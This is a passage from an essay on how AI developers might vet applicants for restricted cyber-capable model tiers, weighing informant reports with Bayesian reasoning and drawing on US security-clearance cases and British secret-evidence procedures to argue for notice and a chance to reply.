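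| C | The source heard it from someone else |
| D | There is no means of assessing it, as with some anonymous tips |
| E | The officer suspects that it is false |

To grade information B, officers must make sure that the supporting intelligence comes from a different original source. The College of Policing also tells staff to question the source about how reliable the information is before they grade it. The colleague's report would start as a 2D, which means that the source is untested and nobody can yet assess the information. It would become a 2A if he then said he had watched the sale, or a 2C if he said he had only heard about it.

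The police system suits a developer better than the Admiralty code because its grades are easier to use with Bayes' rule. The Admiralty number is meant to reflect how likely the information is to be true given everything else the officer knows, so it already includes a judgement about how common such behaviour is. An adjudicator who combines it with the base rate counts that judgement twice. Police grades A to D mostly describe how the information reached the police, which is what an adjudicator needs to estimate the likelihood ratio.

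Grade C is too broad, though, because it would cover both a rumour at a conference and a confession by the researcher himself, which is far stronger evidence. The model intake record distinguishes the two, so a developer that uses the police grades should keep that record as well.

### Grudges and old reports

Learning that an informant has a grudge should lower the likelihood ratio, but the report still counts as evidence, because a quarrel prompts true reports as well as false ones. If a colleague would, after a bitter quarrel, report 90 per cent of dangerous people and 10 per cent of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio falls from 60 to 9. The probability that the applicant is dangerous then falls from 5.7 to 0.9 per cent, which is still about nine times the base rate.

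Malicious reports also make honest ones weaker evidence, because the adjudicator can't tell them apart. As access becomes more commercially valuable, rivals have more reason to report each other. If invented accusations raised the share of harmless applicants with a report from 0.5 to 2 per cent, the probability that an applicant with one report is dangerous would drop to about 1.5 per cent.

A liar can tailor an accusation to the published grounds, so detail that could be proved wrong is a better sign of honesty than a match with those grounds. If the colleague names the software flaw and the month of the sale, staff can check whether the researcher could have known about the flaw by then. Someone making up a story risks being caught by such details, and will often prefer a vague claim, such as that the researcher "has links to criminals". Staff still need to check the details, because a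 former colleague knows enough about the researcher's real work to make a false story sound right.

Old reports have a different weakness. A report about someone's conduct eight years ago is evidence of what he was like then, and he may have changed. If half of the people who were dangerous then have since stopped, the chance that the researcher is dangerous now is about 3 per cent instead of 5.7, even if the report was as good as any other. An old allegation is also harder to check and to answer, because people delete messages and forget where they were. The adjudicator should go by the date of the alleged event, because a company can pass an eight-year-old story to another company in a report dated this week.

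### What a reply is worth

So far the researcher has had no chance to answer. Suppose the developer asks everyone with a report against them to respond to the allegation, and a good reply clears 80 per cent of the harmless people and 10 per cent of the dangerous ones, who lie successfully. That leaves about 10 of the 50 harmless people under suspicion and, on average, 2.7 of the 3 dangerous ones. An applicant whose reply fails to clear him therefore has about a 21 per cent chance of being dangerous, up from 5.7 per cent. If his reply succeeds, the chance falls to about 0.7 per cent.

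The reply helps the developer as well as the applicant. On average, it clears about 40 harmless people and wrongly clears 0.3 dangerous ones, and the adjudicator can spend more time on the remaining 13 or so cases. On these figures, asking applicants to reply would be worthwhile even if they had no legal right to do so.

All of this depends on telling the applicant enough to answer. Suppose a vague question about "concerns over past conduct" lets only 20 per cent of harmless people clear themselves, while 10 per cent of dangerous people do so by bluffing. Someone who fails to clear himself then has a 6.3 per cent probability of being dangerous, hardly more than before he was asked. An adjudicator who took that failure as a sign of guilt would be holding the vagueness of his own question against the applicant.

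If the developer never told the applicant about the report, his silence is not evidence for or against it (its likelihood ratio is 1). But someone could easily write "the applicant has not disputed this" in the file, and a later reader may not realise that nobody gave him the chance. The same phrase could appear in a warning to another company.

An applicant who knows about an allegation may still have innocent reasons for not answering it. A researcher who sold an exploit to a government contractor may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and his lawyer may have told him to say nothing. The adjudicator also shouldn't read much into an answer that seems nervous or angry. The National Research Council found evidence that when others believe truthful people are guilty, those people may show the physical reactions polygraph examiners expect from liars.

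### How likely is likely enough?

Whether to refuse someone depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as how likely it is. Let C be the harm from a false refusal, including the applicant's lost work and the software flaws left unfixed without his help. Let L be the harm from a false approval, counting only what refusal would prevent. L is therefore lower if the applicant could do the same damage with a rival's model.

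If the probability of danger is p, refusing the applicant has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because refusal is a mistake only if he is harmless. Approving him has an expected cost of p × L. Refusal is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

If a false approval is 10 times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold is 1/11 (9.1 per cent). If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1/101 (about 1 per cent), and if it is 1,000 times as bad, 1/1,001 (about 0.1 per cent). The table applies these thresholds to the invented figures.

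| What the adjudicator has | Chance of danger | L is 10 × C | L is 100 × C | L is 1,000 × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.07% | Approve | Approve | Approve, narrowly |
| One report, applicant not asked | 5.7% | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| One report, good reply | 0.7% | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| One report, reply fails to clear him | 21% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Two independent reports | 78% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

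The applicant's reply can change the decision whether the developer considers one false approval as bad as 10 false refusals or as bad as 100. At 10, the developer would approve the researcher on the report alone, but a poor reply could lead to refusal. At 100, it would refuse him on the report alone, but a good reply could lead to approval. The decision on the report alone changes at about 17, because there are about 17 harmless people with a report for each dangerous one. An adjudicator may be right to refuse people on a single unanswered report, but he should be willing to say that doing so treats one false approval as worse than about 17 false refusals.

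When L is 1,000 times C, the threshold is about the same as the base rate, so an applicant about whom the developer knows nothing is on the borderline. An applicant with an empty file gets through only narrowly, and if L were more than about 1,420 times C, a developer using the formula would refuse him and everyone else. At 1,000, a good reply is no longer enough to get anyone approved, because it still leaves a probability of 0.7 per cent, seven times the threshold.

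If a single mistake would do so much harm that any suspicion should be enough to refuse an applicant, an adverse report adds almost nothing to the case for refusal. People who favour secret reports often argue that the harm would be that great, and the American rule that adjudicators must resolve doubts about a security clearance in favour of national security has a similar logic. Harm that great would give the developer a reason to withhold the model from nearly all individuals, whether or not anyone had reported them. It would be inconsistent to refuse one applicant because a former colleague wrote a letter while admitting thousands of strangers the developer had barely examined.

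The formula also leaves out the options of gathering more evidence and choosing an outcome short of refusal, such as a more closely monitored account. Both options weaken the case for immediately refusing someone because of a report that nobody has checked.

### Which conclusions survive if the numbers are wrong

All these numbers are guesses. Nobody knows how many applicants to a cyber tier would misuse it. The pathogen programme's refusals don't help much, because they depend on legal categories and most of the people refused may not have been dangerous. The base rate can also change, since more criminals may apply once they hear that a scheme is easy to get into. Someone who reads a figure like 5.7 per cent in a file may also mistake it for a measurement.

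We can answer the objection by varying the guesses. The next table gives the chance of danger after one report, for base rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and likelihood ratios from 10 to 300.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio 10 | Likelihood ratio 60 | Likelihood ratio 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 5.7% | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 38% | 75% |

In eight of the nine cases, an applicant with one report against him is more likely to be harmless than dangerous. The exception is the case in which 1 applicant in 100 is dangerous and the report is of an unusually reliable kind. In general, a single report makes an applicant more likely to be dangerous than harmless only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the number of harmless applicants per dangerous one.

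Some of the other conclusions don't depend on the figures. A report that only repeats another adds no information, whatever the base rate. Asking the applicant for a reply is informative whenever harmless people can clear themselves more often than dangerous people can, and that difference is likely to be larger when the question is more specific. If informants know about fewer than half of the dangerous applicants, most of those applicants will go unreported, however well the adjudicator weighs the reports he has.

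The result for two independent reports depends much more on the assumed likelihood ratio. If each report has a ratio of 10 instead of 60, the probability falls from 78 per cent to about 9 per cent. An adjudicator should therefore be wary of a rule that two reports are always enough.

The decision to refuse someone on one unanswered report is also sensitive to the assumed base rate. With L at 100 times C, the threshold is about 1 per cent, and the table has figures well above and well below that. Two sensible adjudicators could disagree about the researcher because they assumed different base rates. Neither has data on the base rate, so arguing about it is unlikely to settle the disagreement. They could learn more by asking the colleague whether he saw the sale, since his answer could greatly raise or lower the likelihood ratio.

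## Telling the applicant the case and hearing the reply

Like the colleague, the researcher is worth asking. He knows whether he sold an exploit and what he learned about the buyer, but he can't explain a sale that nobody has mentioned to him. American officials and judges have argued since the 1950s about how much to tell people in his position, mostly in disputes over security clearances. Those disputes produced the fullest procedure a developer could copy.

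### The engineer who could not question his accusers

The leading case is *Greene v. McElroy*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1959. William Greene was the general manager of ERCO, a Maryland firm that made equipment for the armed forces. He had joined as a draftsman in 1937 and later designed a rocket launcher that the Navy used for years. In December 1951 a military board revoked his clearances on the grounds that between 1943 and 1947 he had mixed with Communists, visited Russian Embassy officials and attended a dinner given by an alleged front organisation.

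Greene appealed to a second board, which heard him the next month. He said that the Communists were friends of his former wife, and that her politics were a main reason the marriage had failed. He had gone to the embassy to sell ERCO's products, and the firm's executives confirmed this. Within a week the board cleared him for Secret work.

In April 1953 the Secretary of the Navy barred him again, this time without a hearing. ERCO had no work for a general manager who couldn't see the Navy's projects, so it dismissed him, and he couldn't find another job in aeronautics. He had earned $18,000 a year at ERCO, and a year later he was earning $4,700 as an architectural draftsman.

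A third board heard Greene's case in 1954 and upheld the Navy's decision, relying partly on confidential informants. He never learned who they were. Board members normally didn't know either, because they read an investigator's summary and questioned neither the informant nor the investigator.

Greene still had a lawyer, a list of allegations and two hearings, which is more than a refused AI applicant gets today. He could explain the embassy visits because he knew why he had gone. He could do much less to rebut the unnamed people who said he had shared his wife's views, because he couldn't ask what they had heard or whether they disliked him. The third board accepted that he had shared her views and counted his doubtful credibility as a further reason to refuse him.

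The Supreme Court ruled for Greene. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when the government seriously injures someone on the basis of factual findings, it must show him the evidence so that he can try to disprove it. Warren thought this especially important when the evidence is testimony, because witnesses may misremember, lie or act from malice.

The decision was much narrower. The Court held only that neither the President nor Congress had explicitly authorised the Defense Department to take away a man's job by this procedure. It did not decide whether the Constitution would have allowed the procedure if either had authorised it.

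A lower court then ordered the government to expunge the rulings against Greene from its records. By that time he had work that needed no clearance, and he didn't ask for one. In 1964, 11 years after the Navy barred him, he won $46,530.99 for lost pay, according to the U.S. Court of Claims' *Greene* (1964). The award equaled about three and a half years of the difference between his two salaries.

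### The hearing rules that followed

President Eisenhower supplied the missing authorisation in February 1960 with Executive Order 10865, the White House's *Safeguarding Classified Information Within Industry* (1960). Before the government finally refuses or revokes a contractor's clearance, it must normally give him:

- a written statement of reasons, as detailed as national security permits;
- a reasonable chance to reply in writing, under oath;
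- a chance to appear in person and present evidence, with time to prepare;
- the right to have a lawyer represent him;
- a chance to cross-examine people who made statements against him on disputed points; and
- a written decision that says, for each allegation, whether the official found for or against him.

A developer could easily copy the requirement that adjudicators make a finding on every allegation. It stops them from refusing someone on a general bad impression.

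The order has two exceptions for witnesses whom the applicant can't question. The first covers confidential informants who have been gathering intelligence for the government. It applies if the head of the department that supplied the informant's statement certifies that naming the informant would substantially harm the national interest. The second covers other witnesses who can't testify because of death, serious illness or another cause that the department head considers good enough. For these witnesses, the department must also have decided that the statement appears reliable and relevant, and that ignoring it would substantially harm national security. If the witness is dead or seriously ill, the applicant still learns the witness's name and what the witness said.

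Using either exception makes refusal harder. The applicant must get a summary of the information, again as detailed as national security permits. Officials must take into account that he couldn't cross-examine the witness. Only the head of the department can refuse him, and only after personally reviewing the case. A Secretary of Defense has little time for this, so his staff have a good reason to look for a witness who will testify.

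The first exception would not cover the researcher's colleague, because he has not been gathering intelligence for a government. The second might, if the department head accepted his fear of exposure as good cause. But his statement would also have to appear reliable, and nobody has yet asked him how he knows about the sale. As it stands, his report would probably be too weak to use under these rules, which Eisenhower wrote to protect military secrets during the Cold War.

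A department head can bypass the whole procedure if he decides that following it would be inconsistent with national security. He cannot delegate this power, and his decision is conclusive.

### The minimum for everyone else

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets minimum steps for a wider group that includes the government's own employees. According to the Federal Register (1995), a person refused access must get a written explanation and, on request, the documents behind the decision, to the extent that freedom of information and privacy law would allow their release. He can bring a lawyer at his own expense, reply in writing and ask for a review, after which he is told the result, the reasons and who decided. He can then appeal in writing to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

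The order doesn't provide for cross-examination. Under its own terms it creates no rights, and an agency head can withhold any step that would reveal classified information. Someone who relies on it therefore has less protection than a contractor has under the 1960 order.

It does require agencies to let the person appear before someone other than the "investigating entity", and a Pentagon programme ended in 2026 because of that requirement. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which investigates applicants, had also been holding hearings for people it proposed to refuse. *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (ClearanceJobs, 2026) reported that the Justice Department concluded in an opinion of 11 May that an agency can't do both. The Pentagon's general counsel then declared DCSA's decisions from those hearings void and sent the cases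 to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which is independent of DCSA.

The separation ensures that whoever decides the applicant's case sees the evidence fresh. A developer has the same problem on a smaller scale. An employee who has spent two weeks persuading a frightened colleague to talk will find it hard to accept that the colleague was wrong, so somebody else should decide.

### A contractor's case from start to finish

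In May 2025, DCSA sent a statement of reasons to a software engineer at a defence contractor. Jones uses the engineer's case to explain the procedure in *DOHA Hearings*, a guide on a recruitment site for people with security clearances.

A contractor has 20 days to answer the allegations under oath. He must admit or deny each one separately, and he must ask for a hearing if he wants one. If he misses the deadline, DOHA can close the case and revoke his clearance. If his answer shows that the allegations are unfounded, the government's lawyer can withdraw them before any judge sees the case. If neither side wants a hearing, a judge decides from the written record after the contractor has had 30 days to respond to the government's file.

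Hearings usually take place by video. The government always has a lawyer, while the contractor pays for his own, brings a relative or appears alone. Witnesses face cross-examination, but the judge can't compel anyone to attend, so a supervisor who doesn't want to get involved can stay away.

The government must first support its allegations with "substantial evidence", which can be less than proof that they are more likely true than not. The contractor must then rebut or mitigate them under the 13 guidelines, and any remaining doubt counts against him.

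A contractor who loses has 15 days from the date of the decision to give notice of appeal. Three members of an Appeal Board review the judge's decision for harmful errors and accept no new evidence. ClearanceJobs' *Majority of DOHA Appeals Still Result in Clearance Denial* (2021) reported that most appeals failed to win the clearance. The contractor's employer normally has to wait a year from the judge's decision before applying again.

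The software engineer testified by video and lost in January 2026, 266 days after DCSA issued the statement of reasons. A government shutdown accounted for 43 of those days. DOHA publishes no average duration, so her case may not be typical.

Few applicants reach this stage. According to the National Archives' *NISPPAC Public Meeting Transcript* (2026), DOHA's director, Perry Russell-Hunter, told a meeting in March that 98 per cent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. Nearly all contractors who appear before DOHA get their hearing before any refusal.

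DOHA's lawyers check statements of reasons before contractors have to answer them. Russell-Hunter said that in the previous calendar year they reviewed 1,024 and rejected 90, about one in 11, because the facts or the law were wrong. These were formal accusations by a large agency with trained investigators, and the lawyers found the mistakes without hearing from the accused. The figure doesn't show how many final decisions are wrong, but a developer could expect to catch some of its own errors by having a second person read each proposed refusal.

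### Why courts seldom review the merits

Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a naval base that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a security clearance because he had convictions for assault and for illegally possessing a gun, had left two earlier convictions off his application, and had admitted past drinking problems. He lost his job because he didn't have a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. The question was whether the board could judge if the Navy had been right to refuse the clearance.

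In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the substance of a decision to deny a security clearance. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one means predicting what someone might do, which requires expertise in protecting secrets. It also found the board's test unsuitable, because the board asked whether the agency's case was more likely than not to be right, whereas clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials".

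White dissented in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. He accepted that the government has to protect its secrets, but pointed out that the civil service laws already provided a procedure that protected them and gave the employee a hearing on the underlying reasons.

Officials have since cited *Egan* to support much broader presidential powers. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009) argues that the case was originally about what Congress meant by a statute. Fisher had examined more than 180 later rulings, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). Courts can still generally check whether an agency followed its own rules, but they rarely decide whether someone deserved a clearance. How far a president can go in revoking clearances for political reasons is a separate dispute.

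In *Egan*, the Court deferred to the Navy's security judgment after the Navy had told Egan its reasons, let him inspect the evidence, considered his written reply and given him an internal appeal. The Court didn't decide whether an agency that skipped these steps would get the same deference. A developer that refuses applicants without giving reasons or hearing a reply would therefore find less support in *Egan* for arguing that outsiders shouldn't second-guess its security staff.

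### What a private developer owes

The constitutional guarantee of due process restrains governments, so it doesn't normally apply when OpenAI or Anthropic refuses an applicant on its own initiative. Any duty to give him reasons has to come from another source.

The arguments against any duty to tell applicants the case and hear their reply are good reasons not to give everyone a full hearing, but weaker reasons to deny them a short letter of explanation, which takes little effort. One argument is that a company may normally choose its customers if it obeys discrimination and consumer law, and it bears much of the blame if one of them uses its model to shut down a hospital. Another is that a developer that had to defend every refusal might close its scheme to individuals, which would hurt independent researchers more than an unexplained refusal would. Contract law can help the applicant,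 because a company that promises "clear, objective criteria" and ignores them may have breached its contract.

Others would make a company's duties grow with its control over something people need to do their jobs. California courts have accepted a version of this. In *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that a private professional society had to tell an applicant why it proposed to reject him and give him a fair chance to respond, though the process didn't have to resemble a trial. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000), the same court held that an insurer might owe a doctor a fair procedure before removing him from its list of approved doctors, even though the contract let it remove him without cause. The insurer had this duty only if it was powerful enough that removal would significantly impair a competent doctor's ability to practise.

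Both companies have their headquarters in California, but it is far from certain that a court would extend these rulings to AI models. A doctor whom the main insurers reject may have no patients, but a tester without Daybreak can still work with other tools.

In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a military commander didn't owe a hearing to Rachel Brawner, a cook he had barred from the weapons plant where she worked. Annenberg Classroom's *Government Employment Can Be Denied Without Hearing* explains that Congress had given the commander wide authority over the site. The Court also noted that Brawner had lost access to only one workplace, whereas Greene had lost his profession. An applicant refused by one developer is closer to Brawner's position if its rivals offer a comparable model, but closer to Greene's if the leading developers share a warning and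 all refuse him.

Duties may also arise because the government caused the refusal. A private company dismissed Greene because the Navy had told it to keep him out, and the government admitted that its decision had made him lose the job. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a state is responsible for a private decision that it has coerced or significantly encouraged. An order to refuse a named applicant would probably meet that test, while a warning that leaves the developer free to decide probably would not. Anthropic reviews applications for its Specialized Access with the US government, and whether a refusal there meets the test would depend on whether officials advise or in effect decide.

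Even a strong claim of this kind would be against the government, and a foreign tester in Jakarta probably could not make it, because the Constitution gives little protection to foreigners abroad. Where the law allows, the developer can tell an applicant that a government made the decision. An applicant who isn't told may spend months arguing with a company that has no power to change it.

The most persuasive view seems to be that a developer's duties grow with its control over access, because the harm to an applicant depends on what else he can use, not on whether the body that refused him is public or private. But the developer doesn't have to settle the legal argument before writing to the applicant, since his reply would be useful even if the developer owed him nothing.

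### Matching the procedure to the tier

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) offers a way to decide how much procedure is worth having. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
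3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Court ruled against Eldridge, who had received reasons and a chance to reply in writing, and could have a full hearing afterwards. It also thought that written replies work fairly well when a decision depends mainly on doctors' reports, and less well when it depends on whether to believe a witness. A decision based on an informant's allegation depends on whether to believe the informant, so it calls for more than Eldridge got.

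At a low tier, such as Daybreak Blue or Anthropic's Defense Access, refused applicants can still use the public models, so most lose fairly little. But the risk of a mistake is high if the only ground for refusal is one unanswered report, because on the earlier figures about 17 of every 18 such applicants would be harmless. Asking them to reply would take little staff time. The same figures gave about 53 reported applicants out of 10,000, and at three hours each, handling their replies would take one employee about a month. A written exchange with these applicants is therefore reasonable, though a live hearing for everyone would be wasteful.

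At a high tier, such as Daybreak Red or Specialized Access, a testing firm can lose its contracts if it is refused, and a mistaken approval can do far more damage than at a lower tier. That potential damage may justify refusing applicants at a lower probability of danger, but it doesn't justify hearing them less carefully. A reply may clear an applicant, and one that doesn't strengthens the case against him. High tiers also have fewer applicants, and their reviews already take weeks, so a conversation adds little work.

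High-tier applicants are organisations. If a developer tells a firm that it objects to one of the firm's testers, the firm's easiest response is to drop him. Greene faced a similar problem. The developer should therefore write to the tester and give him a chance to answer before his employer hears of the allegation.

The table gives a possible design. The time limits are placeholders.

| Step | Low tier | High tier |
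|---|---|---|
| Notice | The ground and the alleged conduct | Each allegation separately, sent first to the person it concerns |
| Time to reply | 14 days | 30 days |
| Form of reply | In writing, with a call if the case turns on whom to believe | In writing, then a call or meeting, with a lawyer if he wants one |
| Who decides | Someone who did not gather the report | The same, with a second reviewer from outside the security team |
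| Decision | Whether the ground applies, and why | A finding on each allegation |

A new applicant has no access while he waits, so hearing him first adds no risk of misuse. An existing member already has access, so if the report suggests that he may do serious harm soon, the developer can suspend him at once and hear him within days.

### Whether reasons help attackers

Security staff will object that giving applicants reasons for a refusal teaches attackers how to pass. A criminal who learns why he failed can correct the mistake and apply again under another name, and after several attempts he may understand fairly well how the vetting works. Honest applicants rarely reapply under a false name, so they get less practice than attackers do.

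As with published criteria, a developer can tell an applicant why it is refusing him without revealing how it found out. For example, it can say that he sold exploits to criminals without saying that it traced a payment address.

The US Department of Energy does this in public. One entry in its *Summary of Decisions* (2026) records that on 13 February a judge refused a clearance on grounds of personal conduct and drug involvement. Readers can't tell from the entry how investigators found out about the drugs.

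Explaining a refusal without helping the applicant evade later checks is harder when the reason is a lie in his application. If the developer tells a forger that his claimed employer has never heard of him, he will choose an employer that is harder to check. The developer can instead say that it couldn't confirm his employment and ask for a contract or tax record, which an honest applicant should be able to supply. The developer may have to delay a notice during a live police investigation, but that isn't a reason to withhold notices from everyone.

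An entry as brief as the Energy Department's would be too vague for the applicant himself. If the developer told the researcher only that the second ground might apply, he would have to guess whether it meant an exploit, a piece of malware or a stolen password. A more useful letter might read:

> We have information that you sold a working exploit to a buyer you had reason to think would use it illegally. If this is true, it would be a ground for refusing your application. Please tell us about any exploits you have sold, what you knew about the buyers and what checks you made. You may send documents, and you have 14 days to reply. Someone who did not collect this information will make the decision.

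The developer shouldn't send this letter unless the colleague's answers support it. If they do, the letter gives the researcher a specific claim to deny, explain or disprove. It leaves out the date, the software flaw and the colleague's name, but if the researcher told only one person about the sale, he will know who reported him.

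## When the report cannot be disclosed

Even a careful letter about the exploit sale could reveal to the researcher which colleague reported it, and the developer may have promised that colleague confidentiality. The developer can then tell the researcher less, have someone else examine the report on his behalf, or do neither. British and European courts have spent decades deciding when such compromises are fair, mostly in cases about terrorism suspects and security clearances.

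### Six ways to handle a secret report

| What the developer does | What the applicant can do | Risk to the source | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the full report | Answer every point and challenge the source's motive and memory | Highest | Almost none |
| Sends a redacted copy | Answer the points that remain | High, because style and context can identify the writer | A few hours of editing |
| Sends a gist | Deny, explain or disprove the allegation | Depends on how many people could have known | A few hours, including a talk with the source |
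| Appoints a special advocate | Brief the lawyer, who then argues without him | Low | High |
| Has an independent reviewer read the file | Ask for a review and send a general statement | Low | A day or two of the reviewer's time |
| Discloses nothing | Nothing | Lowest | None at first, but mistakes go uncorrected |

The full report is the right choice when nobody needs protection, as with a court judgment or a news story. Redaction may not protect an informant who wrote a letter, because someone who worked beside him for years may recognise his phrasing even with every name blacked out. A gist is safer because staff write it in their own words.

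A developer can also combine these options. The courts have generally wanted the client to have a gist as well as a special advocate, because a lawyer who doesn't know the client's account can give only limited help.

### What a gist has to contain

The leading British case is about control orders, which restricted the liberty of terrorism suspects whom the government could neither prosecute nor deport. The Home Secretary needed only reasonable grounds for suspicion, and a judge could uphold an order on evidence that the suspect never saw. A *special advocate*, a security-cleared lawyer, could read the secret evidence and argue for the suspect. The House of Lords ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009) that this procedure was unfair unless the suspect knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate "effective instructions". All nine judges agreed on the result.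 The European Court of Human Rights had set the same rule a few months earlier in a case about detained suspects.

The suspect does not have to see the evidence or learn where it came from. The European court gave the example of an allegation that someone attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He can show that he was elsewhere, or had another reason to be there, without knowing who reported him. If he learns only that he is suspected of extremism, he can do no more than deny it.

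Suppose the colleague has now answered the developer's questions. He says that in spring 2023 he watched the researcher agree the sale in an online chat, that the buyer refused to give a name, and that the researcher joked about not wanting to know. A cautious employee might write this gist:

> We have received information about your past commercial activities that raises concerns about your suitability. Please send us your comments.

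The researcher can't tell whether this concerns an exploit, an unpaid tax bill or a client who disliked his work. A better gist would be:

> We have information that between 2022 and 2024 you sold a working exploit for business software to a buyer who refused to say who he was, and that you went ahead without checking. Please tell us about any exploits you sold in those years and what you knew about each buyer.

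He could answer the gist with a broker's contract, or with accounts showing that he sold no exploits in those years. The gist leaves out the month, the software flaw, the chat and the joke. The joke would be the most dangerous detail to include, because only one person may have heard it. The three-year period covers several jobs and sets of colleagues, and asking about all his sales makes it harder to tell which sale the informant described.

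### When any gist would identify the source

The better gist works only if several people could have known about the sale. If the colleague was the only witness, any description specific enough for the researcher to recognise the event also points to the colleague. A vaguer description protects the colleague, but the researcher can't answer it. Redrafting can't solve this, but a second, independent source would help, because the researcher could no longer be sure who had talked.

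The same problem came up in the case of Kashif Tariq, a British immigration officer who lost his security clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin in 2006 over a plot to attack transatlantic flights. The police released the brother without charge, but a court later convicted the cousin of conspiracy to murder. Nobody suggested that Tariq was involved, but the Home Office feared that someone might pressure him to abuse his position. He sued for racial and religious discrimination, and the Home Office wanted to use secret evidence in its defence.

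In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that Tariq had no absolute right to a gist of the allegations against him detailed enough to let him instruct his lawyers. Lord Brown, one of the judges, imagined a relative telling the vetting staff in confidence that an employee saw more of certain suspects than he had admitted. Officials might safely tell the employee that they were not satisfied with his assurances, but telling him where his account differed from the relative's would betray and perhaps endanger the relative.

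Before sending a gist, the developer's staff should list everyone who could have known what it contains. The colleague can help, because he knows who else was there and whom he told. If the list has only one or two names, staff can ask whether he would accept the risk of being identified, but they should make clear that he is free to refuse. They can also look for evidence that doesn't come from him, such as an advertisement for the exploit on a public forum, and ask the researcher about that instead.

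Another possibility is to ask every applicant for a cyber tier whether he has sold exploits, to whom, and what checks he made. The researcher would get a chance to explain the sale, and the question would reveal nothing about the report because everyone gets it. It is a poor substitute for a gist, though, because he doesn't know that anything depends on this answer. If he says he has sold none, the adjudicator can't simply call that a lie, since the only evidence against it is the report the adjudicator is trying to check.

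### Special advocates and their complaints

A British special advocate first meets the excluded person and learns their side of the case. After reading the secret material, the advocate normally can't talk to that person again without permission. The advocate can argue that the government should disclose more, and can cross-examine its witnesses in a closed hearing.

Tariq's case gives an idea of what this can achieve. When the tribunal explained why it would hear some evidence in secret, a minister, or an official acting for him, had one paragraph rewritten and another deleted. Officials claimed that national security required the deletion, but the deleted paragraph only summarised an argument the Home Office had made in front of Tariq's own representative. Tariq got the full text about two months after the edited one, and the judges thought his special advocate had probably brought this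 about. Lord Kerr, who dissented, found it troubling that anyone had needed to intervene.

A special advocate can't supply facts that only the client knows. The advocates in *AF* agreed with another judge that they can usually test whether evidence is reliable and consistent, and suggest innocent explanations. But they can't offer an explanation that hasn't occurred to them, or prove one without evidence. The researcher's advocate could press the colleague on whether he had read the chat, but couldn't know that a broker had told the researcher the next day that the buyer was a government contractor.

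The advocates have also complained about how the government runs the system. Thirty-three of them made a joint submission in 2021 to an official review by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021). In April 2024, a group of 25, including 16 King's Counsel (senior barristers), told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience take new cases until the government fixed the defects. They were most of the practising special advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024). They objected to a lack of support and to the government's failure to respond to Ouseley's recommendations, which came out in November 2022.

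In a paper published by the Society of Conservative Lawyers, Angus McCullough, one of the advocates, distinguishes the unfairness built into any secret hearing from the avoidable unfairness added by poor support. The advocates told the Law Gazette that the excluded people suffer as a result and may not know it. The government replied to Ouseley on 29 May 2024, the day before Parliament dissolved for an election. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) found the reply underwhelming after such a long wait.

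In that reply, the UK Government's *Closed material procedure* (2024), ministers agreed to propose rules for a confidential channel between advocates and the people they represent, but refused to let advocates attend settlement talks. They defended the system, arguing that it lets courts hear claims that might otherwise be impossible to try. Ouseley had concluded that the system was meeting its aims and that most of Parliament's fears about how it would work had not come true.

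The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), which contains Ouseley's review, sets out the defence more fully. Under the older rules, a court that accepted the need to keep a document secret excluded it from the case altogether. The government might then have to pay someone whose claim it could have defeated, and a claimant might lose because the document that proved his case was excluded. Ministers described the choice as "justice through a closed material procedure or no justice at all".

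That is a good argument when someone sues the state and the judge needs the secret documents to find out what happened. It is less persuasive for an access scheme, because nobody is forcing the developer to defend itself and the developer can always decide the application without the report.

Special advocates are also expensive. At the time of *Tariq*, their support office had five lawyers, three administrators, and separate storage and communications. In the case of the man known as AF, the second House of Lords hearing was the eighth substantial hearing overall. A developer could provide similar representation more cheaply by keeping a few outside lawyers on call. It also doesn't have to copy the British limits on contact. It could let the lawyer question the applicant after reading the file, if someone first checks that the questions don't reveal the source. Even so, using these lawyers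 probably makes sense only for the highest tiers of access.

### A reviewer who reads the file

A cheaper arrangement is to tell the applicant nothing specific and have someone independent read the file. The European Court of Human Rights has often accepted this in vetting cases. In 1987 it ruled against a Swede named Leander, who had lost the chance of a permanent job at a naval museum because of a secret police file. The court accepted that vetting works partly because people don't see what is in their files, and it found enough safeguards elsewhere in the system. The judges were more divided about his remedies, holding by four votes to three that he had enough ways to complain, although two of the bodies he could have gone to could only give advice.

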